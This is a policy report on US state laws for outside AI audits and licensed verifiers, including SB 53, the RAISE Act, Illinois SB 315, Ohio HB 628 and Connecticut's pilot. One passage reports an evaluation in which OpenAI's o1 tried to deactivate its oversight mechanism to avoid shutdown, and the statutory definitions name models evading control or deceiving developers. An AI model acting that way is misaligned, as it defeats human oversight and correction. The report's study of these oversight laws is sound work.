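# State laws on third-party AI assessment and how they fit together

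## What third-party AI assessment is and which state laws it serves

Third-party AI assessment is the examination of an AI developer, model or system by a body other than the developer or the state. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties organisation, uses the term for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that many companies already voluntarily pay outside firms to audit their AI systems. Since 2025, US states have begun to write the practice into law.

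California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) all require the largest AI companies to publish how they manage extreme risks. Of the three, only the Illinois law also requires them to hire an outside auditor every year.

### Who does what

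An assessment can involve four parties. The developer builds the model and holds most of the evidence about it, such as test results and security records. The assessor examines that evidence, or the model itself, and writes up the findings. An approving body decides who may work as an assessor. The regulator receives reports and can take a developer to court.

Some schemes have no body that approves assessors. In Illinois, for example, the developer chooses its own auditor, who must meet conditions in the statute. California's 2026 laws give the state a role in designating or registering assessors. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a state has licensed, approved or designated as an assessor, though the exact meaning varies by state.

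Whether an assessor counts as a "third party" depends partly on who hires it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish evaluations by the developer (first-party), its contractors (second-party) and outsiders (third-party). They value outsiders for their number, diversity and independence, meaning their lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays is a third party under the Illinois statute but looks more like a second party under this stricter scheme.

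### Audits, evaluations and certificates

In a compliance audit, the auditor examines the company for evidence that it followed a rule, either a statute or its own published safety plan. Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon before releasing it. The auditor would ask for the test records and the release decision, and check that the tests came first.

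In a model evaluation, evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 had reason to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. It tried to deactivate the oversight mechanism in 5% of cases.

A certifier checks a product or company against a fixed standard and, if it passes, issues a certificate that others can rely on. For example, a hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic system could ask the seller for a certificate showing that the system meets a named safety standard, instead of running its own tests.

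These activities overlap, and *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) treats them as a spectrum. An auditor may read evaluation results, and a certifier may need both audit findings and evaluation results. Some outside work is closer to assistance than to inspection. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists designing special tests as one function of third-party assessors when a developer lacks the expertise or staff. The type of assessment still matters when interpreting a result, because a developer that did what its plan required can pass a compliance audit even if its model has dangerous capabilities. Evaluations can miss things too, since CDT notes that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

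### Which models, companies and risks the laws cover

The three laws define their main terms in nearly the same words. The definitions are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

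A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

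Catastrophic risk has a test of scale and a test of cause, and a risk must meet both. On scale, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. On cause, the incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
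- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out harm from information that was already public in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition is narrow enough to exclude biased hiring software and a medical chatbot that gives bad advice to thousands of patients one at a time.

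### The duties the laws share

A large frontier developer's central duty is to write a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a capability reaches them, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and risks from models that the developer uses only internally. The developer must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

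One of the ten topics is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Developers must describe their approach to this. As the California and New York laws are worded, a developer that used no outside assessors could apparently say so and still comply.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a model. Separately, they send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

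Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the state, by deadlines that differ between the laws. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

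Only the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers. Both forbid frontier developers from stopping employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities, and from punishing them for doing so. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Future of Privacy Forum's side-by-side comparison, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, confirms that New York's act has no such provision. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, think the likely reason is that New York's general whistleblower law may already apply.

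The New York and Illinois dates in the table come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by Morrison Foerster. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Who receives incident reports | New whistleblower protection | Annual outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
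| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Yes | Yes |

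*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

### What publication leaves unchecked

All three laws require a company to follow the framework it writes. As Phillips-Robins and Singer describe the California and New York laws, companies choose their own methods and standards but must then keep to them. The state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

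The attorney general can bring that suit only after learning of the breach, and SB 53 provides for no inspections or audits. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and will probably reach only fairly egregious cases. The organisation is an advocacy group and was arguing for a stricter federal law, but its account of what SB 53 lacks matches the text of the statute.

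Several features of the laws make it harder for outsiders to close the gap. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but journalists and academics see only the public version. State officials receive incident reports and the summaries on internal use, but these are exempt from public records requests. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a framework for analysing what they receive, and they doubt whether the states have the capacity to enforce these laws.

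An insider can still report a problem, and the ban on false statements makes a cover-up riskier for the company. But that relies on someone noticing the problem and deciding to report it, whereas an auditor would review the records even if no one had complained.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also object that SB 53 sets no minimum for what companies must promise. A company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework, and still pass an outside audit of its compliance. Closing that gap would take a substantive standard, such as the one in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which barred the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers removed that ban in negotiations,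 according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Earlier drafts also required a third-party audit, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois enacted an audit requirement the following year, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

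### "Trust but verify"

The idea behind these laws comes from the California report. Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Its leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. The final version, published on June 17, 2025, set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

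The reason to trust developers is that they understand their own models better than anyone else does, so policy should draw on their expertise and have them disclose what they know. Verification means making sure that others can independently validate those disclosures.

Bommasani and colleagues argue mainly from history that verification is needed. Tobacco companies had internal research that confirmed the harm of smoking, but they funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately but publicly called such projections speculative. In both cases, the firms that knew most about a danger also had a financial reason to play it down. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available. The comparison shows what such incentives can do, but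 it is not evidence that AI developers have behaved in the same way.

Outside assessment can help even when developers act in good faith. Developers can disclose only what they know, and the report argues that the technology is too new for them to fully understand its risks alone. Outside evaluators may find dangers that the company missed. The report therefore favours a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, since companies' terms of service often forbid them from testing models for safety.

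SB 53 cites the working group's principles in its opening findings but adopts only some of them. The group's report lists three "key instruments to increase transparency": whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing. The corresponding finding in SB 53 repeats the sentence but omits third-party evaluations. The law also contains no safe harbour for researchers.

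*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, takes a more favorable view of the law. It says SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify the results. But it, too, says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The statute gives the state documents and a right to sue, which provide little verification unless someone has the skill and access to test the claims in those documents.

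State lawmakers have since tried several ways to supply that skill and access. The Virginia bill numbers below come from Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

- 2025–2026, licence: California, in a 2025 bill, and then Ohio and Minnesota consider state-licensed private verifiers.
- 2026, study: Virginia directs a study of independent verification organizations (HB 797 and SB 384).
- 2026, pilot: Connecticut creates a pilot programme for outside verification.
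- 2026, designation and registry: California enacts SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors.
- July 6, 2026, mandatory audit: Illinois enacts SB 315, with the audit duty starting on January 1, 2028.

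## Licensed verifiers with a defence in court: California's 2025 bill, Ohio and Minnesota

Under bills in California, Ohio and Minnesota, the state would license or designate private organisations to verify AI products. Verification would be voluntary, but developers that used it would gain protection if someone later sued over an injury. California's legislature took up the idea in March 2025, Ohio's in December 2025 and Minnesota's in March 2026. California dropped the protection before passing its bill, and the other two bills have not passed.

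These bills cover far more products than the frontier AI laws because they apply to any AI model or application, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. A medical chatbot could qualify as easily as a frontier model. The protection applies only in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, so it would not help a company sued over biased hiring software.

### Regulatory markets and Fathom's version

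The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, who calls it a regulatory market. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way to reach it. Every company in the industry must hire one of them but can choose which. A private regulator whose clients miss the target can lose its licence.

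Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Competition should give licensed private regulators a reason to invest in better and cheaper methods. It could also tempt them to be more lenient than their rivals, so the scheme depends on the government monitoring results and withdrawing licences.

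The nonprofit Fathom brought the idea into state legislation by sponsoring California's SB 813, according to its press release (Fathom, 2026). In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill and argues for it. In Ohio, Hadfield and Fathom's senior director, Lauren Wilson, testified for HB 628. The three bills clearly share a template. They define an AI model and a security vendor in nearly the same words, and they list almost the same five grounds for withdrawing a verifier's approval.

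The template differs from Hadfield and Clark's proposal in two ways. Verification is voluntary, so the bills have to offer companies something in return. Private verifiers also have more say over the goal. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set it, but under the Ohio bill the verifier proposes what counts as acceptable and the attorney general decides whether the proposal is adequate.

### California's SB 813 in 2025

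SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' records. On March 26 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with an AI bill (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2025). The attorney general would designate one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for renewable three-year terms, and the MROs would certify AI developers and products.

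Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing AI products and dealing with severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. The plan would also specify how long a certificate lasts and how large an update would require a new one. The attorney general could not modify the plan. To show its independence from the AI industry, the applicant would audit its own board, funding and resources each year and report the findings.

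Certification initially gave defendants an affirmative defence, which is stronger than a presumption. A defendant could defeat an injury claim by showing that the product was certified at the time. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on April 29, called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

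McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The injured person could overcome this presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Only developers could use the presumption, whereas any defendant could have used the original defence. The amendments also limited MROs to certifying products, not companies, and required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules.

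The Judiciary Committee then passed the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which warned of potentially significant costs for the state's Department of Justice. BillTrack50 records that the bill stalled in committee on May 23, 2025. Lawmakers revived it in 2026, and successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that they removed the presumption before it became law that September.

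### How the Ohio licence would work

Representative Ty Mathews introduced HB 628 on December 11, 2025. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* uses the name independent verification organization (IVO) and has the attorney general license them. An applicant must submit a plan that names the risks it wants to verify. For each risk, the plan must include:

- a definition of an acceptable level of mitigation
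- measurable outcomes that stand in for that level, with baselines and targets
- the sources of data and methods of measurement
- a procedure for checking that verified products keep meeting the targets

For example, an applicant might want to verify software that stops construction machines from hitting people. The applicant could propose a maximum number of collisions per 100,000 operating hours and take its data from machine logs and accident reports. The attorney general would have to judge whether the proposed maximum was low enough.

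The plan must also set requirements for developers and deployers, the latter being the people or companies that put an AI product into use in Ohio. It must explain how the IVO will check those requirements, what problems developers must disclose, and how the IVO will order corrections or withdraw its verification. The applicant must describe its staff, its funding and its policies for staying independent.

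The attorney general may grant a licence after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. If the plan is adequate for only some of the risks, the licence covers only those. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, by Ohio's Legislative Service Commission (Maisva, 2026), notes that the bill does not require entities to be licensed or products to be verified. An unlicensed firm could therefore still assess AI products in Ohio, but its clients would get no protection in court.

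The attorney general would appoint an advisory council and could give it the power to grant licences. At least one member would have to represent civil society. Members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them, except through mutual or exchange-traded funds. They also could not take a job with an AI company or an IVO for a year after leaving the council.

The bill is less specific about the independence of the IVOs. It requires the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules, including rules on reporting funding and revenue, but it does not stop a developer from choosing and paying its own verifier.

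After verifying a product, an IVO would have to keep monitoring it. The IVO would have to revoke the verification if the developer or deployer failed to meet the IVO's requirements, cooperate with monitoring, follow its own AI governance policies or make the corrections the IVO ordered. The IVO's annual report would list the products it had verified, and the council would publish a redacted version. The bill does not require an IVO to announce a revocation when it happens.

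An IVO could change its methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the change. If the attorney general did, the IVO would have 30 days to fix its plan. This would let verifiers keep up with the technology, but an IVO could also loosen a test and verify products under the looser version for up to about seven months. Those products would carry the presumption in the meantime.

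**Losing a licence.** The attorney general must revoke an IVO's licence in any of these cases:

- Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- A product it verified causes material harm of the type it was supposed to prevent.

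If the public interest requires it, the attorney general may first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. Without that chance, a single serious accident could put the IVO out of business, and its other clients would apparently lose their protection against later claims. The person hurt in that accident would still face the presumption, because the product's verification was valid at the time.

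The attorney general would charge application and annual renewal fees to cover the scheme's costs. Murphy (2026), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, counts writing the rules, processing applications and oversight among those costs. The fees could also pay for audits of IVOs, but the bill sets no schedule for them.

### What Minnesota keeps and changes

The Minnesota bills, HF 4544 in the House and SF 4636 in the Senate, follow the Ohio design closely. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) has similar provisions on the plan, voluntary verification, continuing monitoring and grounds for revoking a licence. The commissioner of commerce takes the attorney general's role and must delegate powers, including licensing and auditing, to an advisory council, whereas delegation is optional in Ohio.

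Some of the smaller changes in Minnesota's bill could matter in practice. The commissioner is allowed but not required to write rules, so the bill does not guarantee conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. Applicants must also show independence from the AI "community", whereas Ohio's bill uses "industry". Read literally, "community" might exclude university researchers who work closely with AI developers. The word may be a drafting slip, since the Minnesota bill uses "industry" in its section on revoking licences.

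Minnesota would also require verifiers to keep all their assessment and monitoring records for ten years, while Ohio's requirement covers only the documents behind the annual report. An injured person might need those records years later to find out what a developer told its verifier.

The Minnesota bill creates a presumption against liability on the same conditions as Ohio's. Its largest change from the Ohio bill is that it does not specify how a plaintiff can overcome the presumption.

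| | California, March 2025 | California, after the April 2025 amendments | Ohio HB 628 | Minnesota SF 4636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general or advisory council | Commissioner of commerce, through advisory council |
| Protection in injury suits | Complete defence | Presumption of due care | Presumption against liability | Presumption against liability |
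| Who can use it | Any defendant | Developer | Any defendant | Any defendant |
| Limited to the risks verified | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| What overcomes it | Intentional misconduct | Contrary evidence that the court accepts | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury | Not stated |

Neither state is likely to pass its bill in this form soon. Ohio's House Technology and Innovation Committee held three hearings on HB 628 in March 2026, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page showed no further hearings as of September. *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported on November 9 that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI. HB 628 will lapse if it does not pass before the two-year General Assembly ends.

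In Minnesota, the last recorded action on the House bill came on April 7, 2026, in the Commerce Finance and Policy Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026). The Senate bill went to the Commerce and Consumer Protection Committee on March 23 and was still there in June, as track.mn's *SF4636* (2026) shows. The legislature's regular session ended in May, so supporters would need to introduce new bills in 2027.

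### How the presumption would change a lawsuit

Suppose a building contractor uses an excavator with AI software designed to stop the machine when a person comes too close. In heavy rain the software fails to detect a passer-by, and the excavator crushes his foot. He sues the developer, and his lawyers discover that it ran almost no tests in heavy rain.

Under ordinary negligence law, the passer-by must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. He must convince the jury that each point is more likely than not. The developer can respond with evidence of its testing, including any outside assessment, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The passer-by may also be able to argue that the product was defective, which would not necessarily require him to prove carelessness.

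Now suppose that an approved organisation had verified the software for the risk of hitting people.

Under California's amended bill, the court would start by presuming that the developer took due care. The passer-by would introduce the testing records, and if the court found that they contradicted the presumption, the case would continue much as before. The presumption would make little difference to him, because he needed evidence of carelessness anyway. It would matter more to someone with no inside evidence who asked the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

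**Ohio.** The developer would first have to show that a licensed IVO had verified the software when the accident happened, that the injury arose from a risk covered by the verification, and that the software belonged to the market segment named in the IVO's licence, if there was one. The court would then presume that the developer was not liable. To overcome this, the passer-by would have to show that the developer did at least one of the following and that it was a proximate cause of his injury:

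- engaged in intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- failed to keep to what it had told the IVO
- failed to satisfy a condition of the verification
- failed to disclose newly identified risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards or other required information
- failed to make a correction that the IVO had ordered

This list does not include ordinary carelessness, so the lack of rain tests would help the passer-by only if it was reckless, broke a condition or representation, or was a weakness that the developer knew about and did not disclose. The case would depend mainly on what the developer told the IVO, rather than on how carefully it tested its software. If the developer had disclosed the lack of rain tests and the IVO had accepted this, the passer-by would probably lose, even if a jury thought both organisations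 had been careless.

He would also have to meet a higher standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, which Ohio courts describe as enough to produce a firm belief. A jury that thought it 60% likely that the developer had hidden the problem could find for him under the ordinary standard but probably not under this one.

The Ohio presumption also protects the contractor, because the bill does not limit it to developers. The passer-by would have to show misconduct by each defendant he sued. Proof that the developer deceived the IVO would not by itself remove the contractor's protection.

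Minnesota's bill does not say how courts should apply its presumption, so a court would probably apply the state's general rule of evidence on presumptions. That rule requires the other side to produce contrary evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion. The result might be closer to California's weak presumption than to Ohio's strong one. But a presumption against liability as a whole is harder to interpret than a presumption of care, because the bill does not say which facts the contrary evidence must address.

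In a negligence claim, HB 628's protection is closer to conditional immunity than to a presumption, the term used in the bill. Connecticut's pilot programme has a narrower rule about evidence.

### The case for protection

Verification costs money and opens a company's internal records to outsiders, so developers need a reason to volunteer if the law does not require it. Sen. McNerney's office said developers would receive the legal protection in exchange for meeting voluntary standards. SB 813's 2025 findings also stated that a lower risk of litigation would encourage investment.

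Supporters also think private verifiers can adapt faster than a government agency. A group of academics and civil society experts made this argument in a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill as a predictable framework that avoided heavy-handed regulation. But it urged caution about who would certify that companies were making a good-faith effort.

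Wilson spoke for Fathom at an Ohio hearing on March 11, 2026. According to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, she described verification as a "green check" that a product had met a higher standard. She thought it would be especially useful where AI could cause physical harm, as in some health-care applications and construction equipment. She compared IVOs to Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that tests the safety of electrical goods and other products. The comparison supports private testing more than it supports the presumption, because the Underwriters Laboratories mark spread largely through demand from insurers, retailers and building inspectors.

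The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed SB 813, arguing that developers did not need special protection because courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. A developer can use a verifier's standards to show that it took care if those standards are strong, but injured people should not lose their claims because of weak ones. A presumption makes the outcome more predictable for developers, but the public benefits from that only if verification leads to safer products.

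Nobody yet knows whether it would, since no IVO has verified a product under any of these bills. CDT has warned that reliable AI tests are hard to build. That makes a weak presumption easier to justify than Ohio's, because a court could set a weak one aside if a verifier's tests turned out to have missed something important.

### Lenient verifiers and weaker incentives

A developer that wants protection in court has a reason to choose the verifier most likely to approve its product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" in which MROs would lower their standards to attract clients. It also doubted that the attorney general could monitor them continuously. A later section examines evidence from other industries on how payment affects auditors.

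Ohio's bill has some safeguards against leniency. The attorney general must approve each plan, and an IVO can lose its licence when a product it verified causes harm. The threat of losing a licence should work best for frequent, visible accidents such as collisions. It would work less well for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong.

There may also be too few verifiers for a competitive market. The Judiciary Committee reported that Fathom expected only a handful of organisations, including itself, to qualify as MROs. The 2025 bill nevertheless required the attorney general to designate at least one. A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity doubted that any organisation except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. With so few verifiers, developers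 would have less chance to shop around for a lenient one, but verifiers would also face little of the competition that is supposed to improve their methods.

The committee also worried about what companies would do after certification. Liability for negligence gives them a financial reason to keep looking for dangers. With immunity, a company might prefer not to investigate a product, so that nobody could later show it had known about a problem. McNerney's amendments largely addressed this concern by weakening the protection, but Ohio restored much of that protection.

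Ohio's bill gives developers some reason to stay careful. They keep the protection only while they cooperate with monitoring, and an injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the developer concealed a known problem. But a developer that doesn't look for problems will have none to disclose, so the strength of this incentive would depend largely on how much continuing testing each IVO required.

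The California Chamber of Commerce told the Judiciary Committee that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve MROs. TechNet, a technology industry group, preferred established standards bodies and feared that MROs would leave out the industry's views. In Ohio, the state chamber of commerce testified in favour of HB 628.

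No one registered as an opponent at the three Ohio hearings. The Ohio House of Representatives lists six witnesses in favour and one "interested party", Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute. Committee members did raise objections. Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that one member worried that large technology companies would shape the standards to their own advantage. Kolas acknowledged the concern but said mandatory rules would probably cost more and could drive out smaller companies. His reply leaves open how to keep large companies from influencing the verifiers.

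### When voluntary becomes compulsory

Kolas supported the voluntary approach but warned that verification might become mandatory in practice. Customers could write it into their contracts, insurers could charge more for unverified products, and an industry could treat it as standard. A small developer might then have to pay for verification to stay in business. According to the hearing summary, several members shared this concern, and the chair asked Kolas to work with Mathews's office on possible wording to prevent that outcome.

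Fathom expects some of the same pressures to help the scheme grow. Wilson told the committee that public schools and health-care purchasers might be early adopters because they could prefer vendors with a verification mark. HB 628 expressly does not require products to be verified, but a hospital or an insurer could still demand it.

If verification became compulsory in practice, the scheme would be closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, in which every company must buy regulatory services. The main argument for the presumption would also be weaker, because the state would not need to offer developers protection from injured people's claims if customers and insurers already gave them enough reason to seek verification.

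## Connecticut's pilot programme and Virginia's study

In 2026 Connecticut and Virginia also took up private verification, but neither adopted a permanent licence. Connecticut will pilot verification for three and a half years from October 2027. Virginia's legislature turned a licensing bill into an order to study the question.

### How the Connecticut pilot came about

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets out the pilot. The Act is a 153-page consumer protection law that also covers cannabis, fire inspections and architects' licences. The state's Office of Legislative Research, in its bill analysis (OLR (2026)), traces the section to SB 5, a separate AI bill. The Act repealed and replaced an earlier version of the pilot in section 33 of SB 5.

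OLR calls the two versions "substantially similar", but they differ in what the organisations would check. Under SB 5, as OLR describes it, the organisations would have checked compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Under section 47, they check whether AI models follow best practices for preventing harm to people, property and data privacy, among other things. State law does not supply those best practices, so someone else has to write them.

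The Department of Consumer Protection, which licenses engineers and real estate agents and enforces food safety rules, will run the pilot. It has long experience deciding who may do regulated work, but judging tests of AI models takes a different skill, which the department must acquire "within available appropriations". Section 47 provides no money and sets no fees, whereas under Ohio's bill verifiers would pay enough to cover the state's costs. If the department cannot spare the staff, the pilot could start late or stay very small.

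Connecticut's pilot is voluntary for developers. The statute refers to persons "seeking verification" and to persons "participating", and no clause obliges a developer to do either or penalises the release of an unverified model. Some press reports wrongly described the pilot as a check that developers must pass before they release a model.

Section 47 covers AI models but does not define them, and it leaves out the AI applications that Ohio's bill mentions separately. This may matter little in practice, because an organisation must reassess a model when its deployment context or intended use changes. That requirement suggests the organisation should examine the model in the setting where people use it.

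### What an applicant must propose

An organisation that wants to join the pilot must describe the harms and risks it intends to address. For each risk, it must propose nearly the same four things as an applicant in Ohio: an acceptable level of risk, metrics that can show whether that level produces beneficial outcomes, targets for those metrics, and a protocol for checking that verified models keep meeting those targets. The protocol must explain how, where appropriate, the applicant's methods align with guidance from bodies such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization.

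In this invented application, a nonprofit called Dosewatch wants to verify models that answer the public's questions about medicines. One risk it lists is that a model recommends a dangerous dose.

| What the Act requires | What Dosewatch proposes |
|---|---|
| Acceptable level | At most 1 in 10,000 answers about doses could cause serious harm if the user followed it |
| Metrics | Share of test answers that either of two pharmacists rates as dangerous; confirmed poisonings per million conversations about doses |
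| Targets, data and methods | No dangerous answers to 30,000 test questions adapted from calls to poison centres; no more than one confirmed poisoning per million conversations, counted from the developer's and poison centres' reports |
| Protocol | Full test before verification, every year and after any material change; annual results to the department; procedures matched to NIST's guidance on AI risk |

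The number of test questions needed depends on the acceptable rate of dangerous answers. If a model gives no dangerous answers in *n* independent tests, its true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, Dosewatch needs 30,000 questions without a dangerous answer. The same result on 300 questions would support a limit of only 1 in 100. Even the larger test is informative only if its questions resemble those real users ask.

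Strict limits are expensive to check. At one minute per answer, each of the two pharmacists Dosewatch needs would take 500 hours to check 30,000 answers. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, each would need only 50 hours, so an applicant has a financial reason to define a higher level of risk as acceptable.

The choice of unit also matters, because a rate per answer can make the risk to each user look small. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who asks 20 questions about doses in a year has about a 1 in 500 chance of receiving at least one dangerous answer. An applicant that stated its limit per user would have to state the 1 in 500 figure.

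Dosewatch drafts every entry in the right-hand column, including the definition of acceptable risk. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by contrast, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them. Connecticut's main chance to influence the standard is when the department decides whether to approve an applicant.

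The Act gives the department little guidance on approving organisations. Section 47 directs it to approve "not more than five" but sets no minimum number and no test of adequacy. Ohio's attorney general, by contrast, would have to find every element of a plan adequate. Connecticut's commissioner can prescribe the application form and demand additional information, and could use these powers to publish his own criteria.

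Without common criteria, the department might approve two organisations that verify the same kind of model against limits that differ by a factor of ten. In a pilot, this variety could help the department compare a strict standard with a lax one. But it could mislead patients into assuming that two "verified" chatbots are equally safe.

The rest of the application covers the organisation's audit methods, procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, staff qualifications, governance and policies on conflicts of interest. The Act sets no conflict-of-interest rules of its own. It also does not specify who pays for verification, so an organisation could presumably charge the developers it verifies.

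### What organisations must do once approved

Each approved organisation must set minimum standards for developers that seek its verification and have procedures for suspending or revoking that verification. It must also share data and an annual report with the department.

The organisation must require participants to take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public". The Act does not define this phrase, which could mean publishing the test results or only the fact that a model has passed. The Act also does not require the department to publish the annual reports, so public access to results may depend on what each organisation requires of its clients.

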